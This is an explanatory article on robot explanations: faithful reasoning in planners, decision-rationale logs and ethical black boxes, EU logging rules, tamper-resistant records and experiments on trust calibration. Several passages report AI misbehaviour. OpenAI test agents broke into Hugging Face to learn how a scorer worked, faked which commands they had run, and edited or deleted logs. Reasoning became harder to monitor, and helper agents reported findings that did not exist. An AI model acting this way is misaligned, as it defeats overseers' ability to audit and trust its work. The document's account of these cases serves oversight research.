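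Better driving doesn't always come with better reasoning. Foutter and colleagues tested the driving model Alpamayo on 200 scenes before and after reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards good results. An annotator judged whether the model's reasoning fitted each scene. After reinforcement learning, the model often planned better paths even when its reasoning was no better or had become worse.

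They then trained a planner of their own to keep its reasoning consistent. A separate model, Pinocchio, checked five links:

- whether the description fits the scene
- whether the justification follows from the description
- whether the chosen manoeuvre follows from the justification
- whether the path carries out the manoeuvre
- whether the path fits the justification

On roads in Germany, where the planner hadn't trained, all five links held in 61% of cases, compared with 43% for a version trained only to follow the right path. Its path error was about 4% higher. Google's Gemini model scored these results and had also labelled Pinocchio's training examples, so the planner may partly have learned to produce answers that Gemini scores well. Gemini's judgments matched those of the majority of human annotators in 87% to 95% of the cases they checked.

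Foutter and colleagues prove that, under their strict definition, faithful reasoning must pass all five checks, but they acknowledge that unfaithful reasoning can pass too. A robot could choose its path from the camera image and also generate a consistent explanation that played no part in the choice.

As a harder test, they added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. Their planner recognised the hazard and responded to it for the stated reason in 7.6% of scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. They describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but the difference is only two scenes, five compared with three. More importantly, every model failed in more than nine out of ten scenes.

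The reasoning of newer models won't necessarily be easier to check. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of its language model GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor.

### When a language model speaks for another system

A hospital could also have a planner choose the route and a language model explain the choice. Changing the model's explanation can't change the route, so the test by intervention doesn't apply. The explanation is faithful only if it correctly reports what the planner did. If the model is given only the route and the time of night, it may well make up the story about noise.

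One remedy is to give the language model facts from a knowledge base and ask it only to reword them. Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models*, using a robot arm that helps a person inspect metal cases for computer drives. Their knowledge base uses an ontology, a formal description of the kinds of things in a domain and how they relate. The system then uses logical rules to derive comparisons, such as which of two plans was faster.

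In 18 runs, the robot and a person inspected a tray of 12 cases. The software recorded how long each run took, how many inspections it needed and how often the robot was unsure. It marked a run as typical if each of these values fell within the narrowest range that covered at least 68% of the runs. It then compared every pair of runs, which produced 153 accounts in stiff, repetitive language. A language model had to shorten and simplify each account without changing its meaning.

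At the most detailed level, rewriting cut the average account from 1,789 words to 132, or from about 12 minutes of speech to less than one. One rewritten account was still 941 words long and harder to read than the original. Generating an explanation took roughly 10 to 20 seconds, which is a long wait for a nurse.

The evidence that the rewritten accounts kept their meaning is weaker. The researchers compared how often each word appeared before and after rewriting, leaving out common words such as "and." On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity was between 0.71 and 0.87. But "A is slower than B" and "B is slower than A" contain the same words, so this measure would give them a score of 1. The researchers read the results to check for unexpected content and recommend that anyone using the method do the same. They didn't report how many statements were false, and they left a user study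 for future work.

A knowledge base limits what the language model reads but not what it writes, so the hospital's software should also check the finished sentences:

| Sentence | What the knowledge base contains | Allowed? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "B takes 90 seconds, and A takes 108 on average." | Both times | Yes |
| "A was blocked." | Only a 40% estimate | No |
| "I took B to avoid noise." | Nothing about noise | No |

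A true statement may not be the reason for the robot's choice. If the hospital's records show that B is quieter than A, the software could approve "B is quieter" as an explanation even though the planner didn't use noise data. The knowledge base therefore has to mark which facts the planner used and, as with replanning, keep the values they had when the choice was made.

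## What should a robot record about its decisions?

An investigator who asks about a late delivery three weeks afterwards has to work from whatever the robot saved at the time. An ordinary log of sensor readings and commands might contain this:

| Time | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| 10:14:02 | At the junction, battery 81% |
| 10:14:03 | Turn right into corridor B |
| 10:14:05 | Both wheels at 0.8 m/s |
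| 10:15:33 | At the ward |

The log shows where the robot went, but it leaves out corridor A because the robot sent no commands about a corridor it didn't enter. It also leaves out the 40% estimate, which is neither a sensor reading nor a command. The same four lines could have come from a robot that calculated A might be blocked, one that a hospital rule had barred from A, or one with no corridor A on its map.

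### One entry in a decision-rationale log

A decision-rationale log is a record, made as the robot acts, of what it believed, which options it weighed and why it chose one. For the corridor, an entry could look like this:

| Field | Entry | Why an investigator needs it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time | 6 October 2026, 10:14:02 | To match the entry with camera images and witnesses |
| Versions | Planner 3.2, map 118 | To run the same choice again |
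| Goal | Supplies on the ward, in the shortest average time | To see what the robot was trying to minimise |
| Belief | 40% chance that A is blocked | To find the estimate that tipped the choice |
| Evidence | A blocked on 4 of the last 10 trips checked | To judge how good the estimate was |
| Rules applied | None that exclude A or B | To rule out a ban as the reason |
| Options | A: 108 s on average; B: 90 s | To see what the robot rejected, and by how much |
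| Choice | B | To compare with what the robot did |
| Confidence | 95% that the supplies arrive within 100 s | To check calibration over many trips |
| Outcome, added later | Arrived after 90 s; bed seen in A | To learn from the trip |

The robot should save every field except the outcome before it turns. If it recorded its belief on arrival, after seeing the bed, it might enter a 100% chance that A was blocked, even though it was only guessing when it turned. It must add the outcome separately, without changing the original entry.

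The confidence field must state which event the probability refers to. By the robot's own figures, B is certainly faster on average but has only a 40% chance of being faster on this trip. "95%" alone could refer to either claim or to something else. If each entry states the event, the hospital can compare a few hundred entries with their outcomes to find out whether the robot is overconfident.

The options field should record only the planner's own evaluations. If the planner chose B without scoring A, the entry for A should be "not evaluated", even though software could calculate the 108 seconds afterwards. If the policy chooses partly at random, the log must also include the random numbers used.

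### The ethical black box

*The case for an ethical black box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) proposed that robots carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder, to help establish how and why a robot caused an accident. Researchers then built versions for two small robots, the e-puck and the MIRO, according to Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022).

Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) presented the draft in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*. They call the box "ethical" because they consider it irresponsible to deploy a social robot without one. The box holds one record identifying the robot and the person responsible for it, one index, and a long series of records of what the robot did. These can include wheel positions, battery level, camera images, sound clips, and commands to the robot with its replies.

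One optional field in the draft standard for black boxes is for decisions. It holds a four-digit code for the action and a line of text for the reason. The robot may leave the reason blank, so a black box can meet the standard without recording any reasons. An investigator also needs the list of codes, because the manufacturer or operator decides what each one means.

Even when a robot records a reason for its decision, the entry may explain little. In the draft's example, a wheeled robot records code 0020 with the reason "obstacle detected". According to a comment, this means that the robot turned left to avoid something on its right. An investigator can check this against the infrared readings, two of which were higher than the other six, but the record doesn't show why the robot turned instead of stopping. The draft allows manufacturers to give a fuller account in the same field, which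 can hold text of any length, or in a field they define themselves.

Data flows only from the robot to the black box, so that it can't affect how the robot behaves. Winfield and colleagues also suggest using the black box to let the robot answer "Why did you just do that?", but they acknowledge in a footnote that this would break the one-way rule, because the robot's control system would have to read the black box. A separate program could avoid the conflict by answering from a copy of the data, as long as it sends nothing back to the control system.

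IEEE 7001-2021, a standard from the engineering body IEEE, covers the overall transparency of autonomous systems. It defines levels from 0, for no transparency, to 5, and scores a system separately for different groups, including users, the general public and accident investigators. For users, the lower levels concern manuals and training material. At level 3, users must be able to ask the system what it has just done and why. At level 4, they must also be able to ask what it would do in a given situation, and at level 5 the system must provide continuous explanations adapted to the user. A robot that kept excellent records could score well for investigators but badly for users if only an engineer could open them.

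### Using the records in an investigation

*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) uses an imagined case to show what a black box could contribute to an investigation. Rose, an elderly woman who lives with an assistance robot, falls while reaching for a high cupboard. The robot should call for help but doesn't. A neighbour finds her, and a paramedic notices the robot moving around the flat, apparently aimlessly.

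The black box shows that the robot had been losing its connection to the smart home's hub for 24 hours and that its cameras and navigation sensors were producing errors. It also shows that the robot asked aloud for help with the connection, a request Rose probably didn't understand. It contains no record of the fall. The records don't show why the sensors were faulty, but a cleaner tells the investigators that she regularly wiped the robot with disinfectant.

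The investigators combine this evidence using why-because analysis, which works backwards from an accident to its causes. For each proposed cause, they ask whether the next event would still have happened without it. They treat Rose's fall and the missing alarm as separate accidents. The robot didn't cause the fall. The alarm failed because of the damaged sensors and the lost connection. Rose's alarm bracelet wouldn't have helped even if she had been wearing it, because it used the same hub. They recommend a backup connection and suggest that the robot report such faults to an engineer instead of to Rose.

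A decision-rationale log might also have explained why the robot was wandering. An entry with the goal "find Rose" and the belief "location unknown" would suggest that it was searching, while an entry with no goal would suggest a fault in the planner.

RoboTIPS, the project behind this work, has also staged accidents with real robots. In July 2022, five volunteers acted out an accident with Pepper, a humanoid robot, and investigators then examined it. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (2024) describes another staged accident, in which a volunteer wore a robotic frame on the upper body. Volunteer investigators interviewed the wearer and the witnesses, then compared their accounts with the black-box data.

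These exercises let researchers try out interviews and records together. At least in the Pepper case, they are a weaker test of whether investigators can recover a robot's reasons, because the team had programmed the robot's behaviour in advance. A harder exercise would use a robot that chooses its own action, and would hide the planner's figures from the investigators until they reach a conclusion.

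### What the law requires

In UWE Bristol's *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?*, a blog post about RoboTIPS, Winfield argues that the law should require every robot to log its internal state, key decisions and samples of its sensor data. Existing rules ask for less:

| Rule | What it requires | How long | Does it require reasons? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | High-risk systems must be able to log events automatically | At least six months, under other articles | No |
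| EU Machinery Regulation 2023/1230, decisions | Certain autonomous machines must be able to record data on safety-related decision-making | One year | Partly |
| EU Machinery Regulation 2023/1230, software | Machines must be able to log interventions and new versions of safety software | Five years after the upload | No |
| UN Regulation No. 157, automated lane keeping | Cars must record events such as switching on, takeover requests and emergency manoeuvres | Depends on national law | A category, for some events |

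Article 12 of the AI Act covers the logging of events that help people spot risks and monitor a system in use. A logged event can be as simple as "stopped at 10:14", without what the robot believed or which options it rejected. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them, but it doesn't specify what a robot must record.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products covered by some EU product-safety laws.

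Neither date is likely to matter for the hospital robot. The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the Act's Annex I. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that this change leaves the technical requirements for AI in machinery to the sector's own law. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists the few articles that still apply to Section B products, and Article 12 isn't among them. Article 12 could still apply if the hospital used the robot for something on the Act's separate list of high-risk uses.

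The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, comes closest to requiring a record of reasons. For autonomous machines whose behaviour or logic evolves, it requires data on the safety software's decision-making to be kept for one year. But it doesn't specify whether the data must include beliefs or rejected options. The records are kept only to show national authorities, on reasoned request, that the machine complies, so the rule gives a nurse no right to see them.

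Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* objects that the Machinery Regulation has no AI-specific duties equivalent to those in the AI Act. The objection seems too strong for recording, because the one-year rule requires more than logging events, but it is more convincing for matters such as data governance. The article says the European Commission has until August 2028 to add the missing safeguards.

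Under the UN regulation, a car must record the reason it asked the driver to take over, such as a planned event, an unplanned event or a system failure. This helps establish who was in control, but it wouldn't explain why the car braked instead of changing lanes.

None of these rules clearly requires the corridor entry, because the robot chose B to save time. If it had avoided A because a patient was walking there, the choice might count as safety-related. A hospital that wants the robot to record its reasons for ordinary decisions should therefore ask for this in its contract with the manufacturer.

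### Answering questions from the log

Few nurses will read a log, so software has to find the relevant entries and turn them into an answer. If the log has separate fields, the software can search it precisely. For example, when a nurse asks, "Why did you take B at quarter past ten?", the software can look up the entry by the choice and the approximate time.

Free text has to be searched by meaning. A neural network converts the question and each piece of text into lists of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings. The software passes the closest matches to a language model, which writes the answer. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, can go wrong if the search finds a record of the wrong trip, such as yesterday's, or if the model reports a 40% chance of a blockage as a certainty.

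Gebellí, Garrell and colleagues (2025), in *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions*, tested language-model explanations for a kitchen robot and a hospital robot that patrols a rehabilitation unit. The patrol robot alerts nurses to problems such as a patient on the floor, and staff can then ask about the alert. The researchers read a tenth of the generated answers and found them truthful. They had expected this because they gave the model only the causes and circumstances it needed, extracted from the recent logs. The result doesn't show how often a model would be wrong if it had to find the right entry in three weeks of logs.

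Their main interest was in shortening explanations for people who already know part of the answer. After each explanation, a language model lists what the user has probably learned, and the software stores these facts with the date. When the user asks something new, the software looks for related facts and estimates the chance that the user still remembers each one:

$$P = e^{-\lambda t}$$

Here $t$ is the time since the explanation and $\lambda$ sets how fast people forget. If $\lambda$ were 0.02 per day, the user would have an 87% chance of remembering the explanation after a week and a 55% chance after 30 days. The robot gives shorter answers when the user is more likely to remember.

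The researchers compared three ways of searching for related facts: with the user's question, with the extract from the robot's log, or with a full explanation that the software had written and would later shorten. The table shows the results one week after the first conversation, with the middle of the three non-zero settings for how similar a fact had to be.

| Searched with | Relevant facts found | Cut in length, familiar topic | Cut in length, new topic |
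| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The user's question | 40% | 35% | 32% |
| The log extract | 46% | 46% | 26% |
| The full explanation | 50% | 39% | 3% |

Ideally, the software would not shorten explanations of new topics. Searching with the question shortened them by almost a third, because the same question can have different answers. "Why didn't you pick the apple?" might be about an apple out of reach or one that the robot hadn't seen, and the user may know about only one of these problems. Searching with the full explanation nearly eliminated this error. It still missed half the relevant facts, but that mostly causes some repetition, which is better than leaving out something the nurse has never heard.

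The users were simulated, and the software assumed they had learned whatever it told them. Gebellí and colleagues plan a long-term study with people. Until that study is done, a hospital should be careful about what it lets the software shorten, because a nurse who remembers that A is sometimes blocked may still need to hear today's 40%.

A record of reasoning can reveal much more than a list of commands, as an investigation of AI agents that were software, not robots, shows. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report from the AI evaluation organisation METR, examined about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, along with over 70,000 messages and files the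 agents had shared. The investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how an automated scorer worked, more than to steal answers to their tasks. The commands alone would have shown the break-in but left the motive much less clear.

Three people had too much material to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to other AI agents, which made mistakes. One reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A hospital that uses a language model to search its logs should have it link every answer to the original entries so that a person can check the answer.

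### Storage and privacy

Camera images take up far more storage than the reasons for a robot's decisions. The draft standard suggests saving movement and short-range sensor data every two seconds and a camera image every ten. That is 8,640 images a day, which take up about 2.7 GB if each is about 307 kB, the size in one of the standard's examples. If the robot makes 200 route choices a day and records a 2 kB rationale for each, the rationales take up 0.4 MB.

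The draft nevertheless keeps all operational records in one sequence, and once the storage is full, each new record replaces the oldest. Flight recorders work similarly and typically hold 17 to 25 hours of data, while a car's recorder may hold as little as 30 seconds. With 51,840 movement and image records a day, the robot would need room for over a million records to keep three weeks of history. It would be better to store the reasons separately, so that wheel readings don't overwrite them.

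Separate storage would also help with privacy. Images and sound clips from a hospital corridor can reveal who was ill, who visited them and what a doctor said. The corridor entry contains no names, so the hospital could delete most images after a few days and keep the reasons for a year. It would have to save the relevant images whenever someone reports an accident or a near miss. The reasons can still contain personal information, because anyone with the staff rota may be able to identify the nurse from "nurse says A is clear" at 10:14.

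*Robot Accident Investigation* explains that aviation separates safety investigations from attempts to assign blame so that people will speak openly. If managers used the robot's log to discipline the nurse for a wrong report about A, staff would soon stop reporting to the robot.

### Tampering and false entries

Each record in the draft standard ends with a checksum, a short code that software calculates from the contents. If a storage fault changes the record, the code no longer matches. But the draft specifies a non-cryptographic checksum, so someone who deliberately changes "40%" to "5%" can easily calculate a new code to match. (It also asks for a 64-bit code while leaving room for only 32 bits.)

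A cryptographic hash is a code computed from data in such a way that nobody can feasibly find different data that produces the same code. If every log entry includes the hash of the entry before it, a changed entry will no longer match the hash stored in the next one. The hospital also has to keep the latest hash on a computer that the robot and its manufacturer can't alter, because someone who controls the whole log could change an entry and recompute every later hash.

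The OpenAI case shows that the system under investigation may tamper with the record. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents made it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. The cases Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, but they couldn't rule out better-hidden ones. Some agents also edited or deleted logs within their reach, but OpenAI kept the transcripts elsewhere, and the investigators found no sign that agents had altered those afterwards. A robot should likewise be able to add entries to its log but not change or delete them.

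These protections don't help if an entry was false when the robot wrote it. Engineers can check a planner's entry by loading the recorded version, beliefs and options and running the choice again. If the planner picks A instead of B, the entry is wrong or incomplete. If it picks B again, the recorded figures were enough to produce the choice, although they may still contain a bad estimate. The software should copy these figures directly from the planner, because a language model asked to describe the choice might add a reason the planner didn't use.

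A vision-language-action model may not produce any figures for the log to copy. The log can store the reasoning the model wrote, but that text may have had little influence on the movement, so the field should be called "generated text" rather than "reason". The robot should also save the camera images, the instruction, the model version and any random numbers used for that decision, so engineers can later test whether the text affected the movement.

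## Do explanations lead people to trust a robot the right amount?

Even when a robot gives its real reasons, a nurse may rely on it too much or too little, which means her trust isn't calibrated. *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) cites Lee and See's 2004 review of trust in automation for the view that the goal is calibrated trust rather than maximum trust. It therefore makes sense for people to lose some trust in a robot that malfunctions.

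### Trust, reliance and good decisions

Researchers usually measure trust, which is an attitude, with a questionnaire. They measure reliance, which is behaviour, by counting how often people follow the robot's advice, and they call this figure compliance. Explanations can raise both trust and reliance without helping people spot the robot's mistakes.

Suppose the hospital robot advises a nurse 20 times on which of two corridors is faster. It is right 16 times, and the nurse should overrule it the other four times.

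| The nurse | Right calls followed (of 16) | Wrong calls followed (of 4) | Good decisions (of 20) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hears no explanations | 12 | 2 | 14 |
| Hears explanations that persuade her to follow everything | 16 | 4 | 16 |
| Hears explanations that show her which calls to doubt | 15 | 1 | 18 |

If a robot's explanations persuade a user to trust it enough to follow all its advice, her decisions improve a little, because the robot is right more often than she was. But she also follows its advice when it is wrong. She makes the best decisions when the explanations help her tell good advice from bad.

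Compliance alone can't show whether trust is calibrated. The nurse who makes 18 good decisions follows 16 calls, or 80%, which matches how often the robot is right. Someone who followed 16 calls at random would also have a compliance of 80%, but would make only 13.6 good decisions on average. Researchers therefore have to measure compliance separately for the robot's right and wrong calls.

### Advice from a robot scout

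In *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (2016), Wang, Pynadath and Hill tested explanations that software generates from a robot's decision model. They recruited 160 people online and analysed data from 140. In each of three simulated missions, the person searched eight buildings with a robot scout. The robot scanned each building and declared it safe or dangerous. The person then decided whether to wear protective gear, which took about 30 seconds to put on and 30 to take off. Entering a dangerous building without it was fatal, and the team then had to search the whole town again.

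The robot used a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which is an MDP for situations where the robot can't observe everything that matters. It can't tell directly whether a building is dangerous, so it estimates the probability from its camera, microphone and chemical sensor. It then works out the likely results of calling the building safe or dangerous, weighs the person's health against the time lost, and picks the better option. Templates turn each part of this model into a sentence:

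| Part of the model | What the robot can tell its teammate |
| --- | --- |
| Action | It thinks the doctor's office is safe |
| Belief | It is 67% confident about this |
| Possible outcomes | There is a 33% chance of injury without protective gear |
| Observation | Its sensors have detected traces of dangerous chemicals |
| Sensor accuracy | Its image processing misses armed gunmen 30% of the time |
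| Reward | The protective gear will slow the person down a little |

The experiment compared a version of the robot that gave only its decision with one that added its confidence and one that added its observations, such as seeing no gunmen and hearing a friendly conversation. Some participants worked with a robot that was always right. Others worked with one whose faulty camera missed gunmen, so the robot sometimes called a dangerous building safe.

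Explanations made no significant difference with the robot that was always right. With the faulty robot, they made a large one:

| Faulty robot | No explanation | Confidence | Observations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust in its ability (out of 7) | 4.31 | 6.15 | 6.07 |
| Felt understanding (out of 7) | 3.66 | 5.51 | 5.71 |
| Calls followed | 74.2% | 84.6% | 81.5% |
| Correct decisions | 71.9% | 91.9% | 87.0% |
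| Successful missions | 52.2% | 97.1% | 93.7% |

Both kinds of explanation significantly improved everything in the table except the share of calls followed, and neither did significantly better than the other.

These averages also indicate which calls people followed. If $F$ is the share of calls they followed, $G$ the share of decisions that were correct, and $e$ the share of calls that were wrong, then, as shares of all calls,

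$$\text{right calls followed} = \frac{F + G - e}{2}, \qquad \text{wrong calls followed} = \frac{F - G + e}{2}$$

The robot was wrong on 16.7% of calls, which implies that without explanations people followed about 78% of its right calls and 57% of its wrong ones. When it stated its confidence, they followed about 96% of the right calls and 28% of the wrong ones. When it gave its observations, they followed about 91% and 34%. These figures are estimates because restarted missions may have changed the mix of calls. Still, people seem to have behaved like the nurse who learned which calls to doubt.

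The explanations worked because they differed between good and bad advice. When the camera missed a gunman, the other sensors' readings sometimes conflicted with the camera's, which lowered the robot's confidence. Wang and colleagues suggest that people could follow a simple rule, such as ignoring any call with a confidence below 75%. People who heard the robot's observations could put on their gear when the camera detected nothing but the microphone detected an unfriendly conversation. Without calibrated uncertainty, the robot might have been just as confident when it was wrong, and its explanations would not have helped in this way.

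The trust ratings are harder to interpret. When both robots stated their confidence, people rated the faulty one 6.15 and the one that was always right 6.18. They may reasonably have been rating how useful the robot was to them, but these ratings wouldn't help anyone decide which robot needed repair. Participants also felt they understood how the robot made decisions after hearing only a percentage, which gave them no information about the camera.

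### When people trust a robot more but follow it less

In *Is It My looks?* (2018), Wang, Pynadath and colleagues tested stated confidence again, with 61 students at a US military school. Each student completed eight missions of 15 buildings, each with a different version of the robot. The robot was right about 12 of the 15 buildings, and it stated its confidence during half of the missions.

Putting on the protective gear now took 40 seconds per building. Wearing it in all 15 would have used up the entire ten-minute limit, so students had to choose when to wear it. They lost three minutes if they entered a dangerous building without it. A student would therefore lose the least time on average by wearing the gear whenever the chance of danger was above 40/180, or 22%. Following this rule means overruling the robot whenever it calls a building safe with less than 78% confidence, even though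 the call is more likely right than wrong. A student can't apply the rule if the robot says only "safe" and doesn't state its confidence.

| | No explanation | Confidence stated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust in its ability (out of 7) | 2.99 | 5.07 |
| Felt understanding (out of 7) | 2.75 | 3.65 |
| Identified the faulty parts | 41% | 28% |
| Calls followed | 89.3% | 78.9% |
| Correct decisions | 69% | 85.1% |

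All these differences were significant. Without explanations, students followed the robot in 89.3% of cases, although it was right only 80% of the time. This is overtrust, or relying on a robot more than its accuracy justifies. The same calculation as before implies that they followed about 10 of the 12 right calls in each mission and all 3 wrong ones. When the robot stated its confidence, they followed about 11 of the right calls but only 1 of the wrong ones, which accounts for the drop in compliance.

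Yet the students reported more trust in the robot they followed less. Wang and colleagues think the robot that gave no explanations got low ratings because students had made bad decisions by following it so often. A hospital that relied on a staff survey would have concluded that people trusted this robot too little, when they were actually following it too often.

In *Trust dampening and trust promoting* (2024), Huang and Li divide ways of calibrating trust into those that lower it and those that raise it. They list this experiment among those that lower it, which fits the students' behaviour but contradicts their ratings.

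When the robot stated its confidence, students felt that they understood it better but were less able to name the parts that needed repair, which were the audio and video processing units. They may have relied on the percentage for each decision and stopped wondering where it came from. This would be a problem for a technician who has to find the fault, though it hardly matters to a nurse choosing a corridor.

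In half of the missions, the robot also admitted each mistake and promised to update its algorithms later. This had no significant effect on trust or decisions, perhaps because the students never worked with that robot again and so couldn't see whether it improved.

### Explaining a refusal or a mistake

Trust repair means restoring trust after a robot has let someone down. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), Webb, Huang and colleagues had 38 people play a firefighting game with a robot teammate for about 20 minutes. Halfway through, the robot refused to come and help with a fire. It told half of the players only "I'm busy" and told the rest that it had to help someone evacuate the building first. The robot returned after 30 seconds, and the rest of the game was the same for everyone.

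Average trust initially fell sharply whether or not the robot gave a reason for refusing, from 8.11 to 4.26 on a scale from 1 to 10 without a reason and from 7.95 to 4.74 with one. By the end of the game, it had recovered to 6.21 without a reason and 7.89 with one, a significant difference (p = .03). Webb and colleagues suggest that people react emotionally to a refusal and only later consider the reason for it.

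A longer questionnaire, which players filled in before and after the game, gives weaker evidence that the explanation helped than the researchers imply. Scores fell by 6.35 points when the robot gave no reason and by 5.79 points when it gave one. Only the first drop was statistically significant, but the two are almost the same size. "I'm busy" is also curt, so some of the benefit may have come from politeness.

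In this game, the higher trust was deserved, because the robot had a good reason to refuse and soon came back. But the players couldn't see the evacuation, so a false excuse might have raised trust just as much. The players also needed the robot for some of the fires, so the game couldn't show whether giving a reason makes people more willing to rely on it.

Kox and colleagues compared two explanations for the same accident. In virtual military missions, a human or four-legged robot partner led 44 students around explosives. During each mission, a harmless explosion went off a few metres ahead. In one mission, the partner then admitted that it had given bad advice because its sensor was too weak. In the other, it explained that it had chosen the quickest route because they were losing time. The table shows the students' average ratings before the explosion, after it, and after the explanation.

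| Rating (out of 5) | Explained as an error | Explained as a choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ability | 4.0 → 2.4 → 3.0 | 4.2 → 2.4 → 2.8 |
| Benevolence (concern for the student's interests) | 3.8 → 3.1 → 3.8 | 4.0 → 3.2 → 2.7 |
| Integrity | 3.9 → 3.0 → 3.8 | 4.1 → 3.1 → 3.2 |

The type of partner made no difference. Since every student got an explanation, some of the recovery may have come from time passing without another explosion. But time alone can't explain why ratings of benevolence rose after one explanation and fell after the other.

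To maximize trust, a robot should blame its sensors, but the other explanation may have been better for calibrating trust. Students who learned that their partner would risk their safety to save time had a reason to trust its concern for them less, and they did. Perceived ability rose after the partner admitted that its sensor was weak, which is harder to justify because such a sensor could miss the next explosive too. Kox and colleagues found that some students blamed the sensor rather than the partner, and suggest that the admission may have worked as an apology.

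In *I know this looks bad, but I can explain*, Zhang, Flathmann and colleagues (2024) showed 156 people online scenarios in which a teammate explained what it had done. Explanations increased trust in an AI teammate that had disobeyed orders but reduced trust in one that had lied. This suggests that explanations don't always increase trust, although people may react differently when they depend on a teammate than when they are shown a scenario.

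### Why some explanations make little difference

An explanation can also leave trust unchanged. Welzel, Wohlrab and Obaid (2025) found this in *Trustworthy Conflict Resolution in Human-Robot Interactions*, which tested the humanoid robot Pepper. Twenty people took turns working on a puzzle while sitting in a taped-off area, and Pepper came over to scan their progress. It either asked permission to cross the tape or crossed without asking, and did each with and without an explanation. A researcher controlled Pepper, though it was meant to seem autonomous.

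People trusted the robot significantly more when it asked permission before crossing the tape (p < .001), but explanations had no significant effect on trust (p = .491). The researchers had told participants that no robot should cross the tape, so crossing without permission both broke a rule and took away participants' control, and either could have reduced trust.

Bad timing was only part of the problem. When the robot crossed without asking, it explained itself afterwards, and one participant said it should explain beforehand or not at all. But when the robot asked permission, it gave its explanation before crossing, and trust was still no higher than when it asked without explaining.

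The content probably mattered more. The robot said it needed information for its next task and had to come closer to get it. Some people found the task so simple that they didn't need the explanation. The robot scout's percentages, by contrast, helped people make a decision that could end the mission. Such an explanation is also more useful when the robot makes mistakes, which may be why it helped with the faulty scout but not with the perfect one.

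The two experiments also measured different things. Welzel and colleagues asked people about comfort, safety, predictability and understanding, but the robot gave no advice that they could follow or reject, so the results can't show whether explanations improve reliance. With only 20 participants, the study could also have missed a modest effect on trust.

In other cases, ratings improve but performance doesn't. In a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *The Influence of Adapting an Agent's Explanation Style*, Kap (2022) had 46 people lead a simulated search and rescue team. A robot found survivors and obstacles, gave advice and explained it. For half the participants, the robot used the explanation style that people in an earlier survey had ranked best for each situation. For the others, it picked a style at random.

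People who got the tailored style trusted the robot more, with an average score of 5.32 compared with 4.84. They also found it easier to understand and were more satisfied with its explanations. But they saved 36.2% of the survivors, compared with 34.4% in the other group, which wasn't a significant difference. They also followed the robot's advice less often, 4.7 times on average instead of 6.2. (The printed medians point the other way, but the test result suggests that they were swapped.)

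As in the second scout experiment, trust went up and compliance went down. But this time participants didn't save significantly more survivors, so there is no sign that they were rejecting the advice they should have. Kap points out that changing an explanation's style doesn't change how much information it contains. When he asked participants what had influenced them, they most often mentioned how certain the robot had said it was.

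### Persuasive explanations and overtrust

A robot can sound more certain than it should, which is riskiest for people who can't check what it says. In *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026), Young, Lian and colleagues tested a four-legged guide robot that led people along a hallway with chairs and pedestrians. Two of the 12 participants were blind or visually impaired, and the other 10 wore eye masks. A language model turned what the robot detected into spoken comments of no more than eight words.

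The researchers compared comments about obstacles alone with comments about both obstacles and the planned route, which the robot gave every two or every three seconds. Participants were most satisfied with comments about both every three seconds, rating them 3.74 out of 5, significantly higher than the 3.26 for the same kind of comments every two seconds. Trust followed the same pattern, at 3.81 and 3.49, but that difference was no longer significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

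Satisfaction with the explanations and trust in the robot were almost perfectly correlated (r = .949). Young and colleagues conclude that better explanations are critical for increasing trust. The correlation can't establish this, since people who liked the robot may have given high ratings on both questionnaires. The study also had no condition without explanations.

Both participants who were blind or visually impaired said that the robot's definite way of speaking made them trust it, and one remarked that "it wasn't guessing." But the robot sometimes announced a turn that wasn't there. Its object detection also failed to recognise walls and support beams, and some participants had minor collisions with them. Limiting comments to eight words leaves little room to express uncertainty, and someone who can't see the hallway may not find out that a comment was wrong until they walk into something.

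Developers who judge explanations by trust ratings may choose ones that lead people to trust a robot too much. Webb and colleagues describe an experiment by Bai and Chen in which a robot departed from a person's directions and then gave one of several explanations. Trust recovered most when the robot blamed outside circumstances and least when it admitted a failure of integrity. A developer who picked the explanation with the best ratings would have a hospital robot blame a blocked corridor even when it had ignored a nurse's instruction, and the nurse would keep giving it instructions that it might not follow.

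A hospital can test for this by comparing real explanations with empty ones. Suppose the robot tells one group of nurses only that corridor B is faster. It tells a second group that it has checked its map and chosen the best corridor, which sounds like a reason but is equally true of good and bad advice. It tells a third group its estimate that corridor A is blocked. The hospital then counts how many right and wrong recommendations each group follows. If the empty explanation leads nurses to follow more wrong recommendations, it has increased their trust without helping them spot mistakes.

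Neither scout experiment tested an explanation that contained no useful information, so some of the extra trust may have come from the robot simply saying more. This is less likely to explain the better decisions, because such an explanation would not have helped people tell which of the robot's judgments were wrong.

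## Do explanations help a team recover from mistakes and learn?

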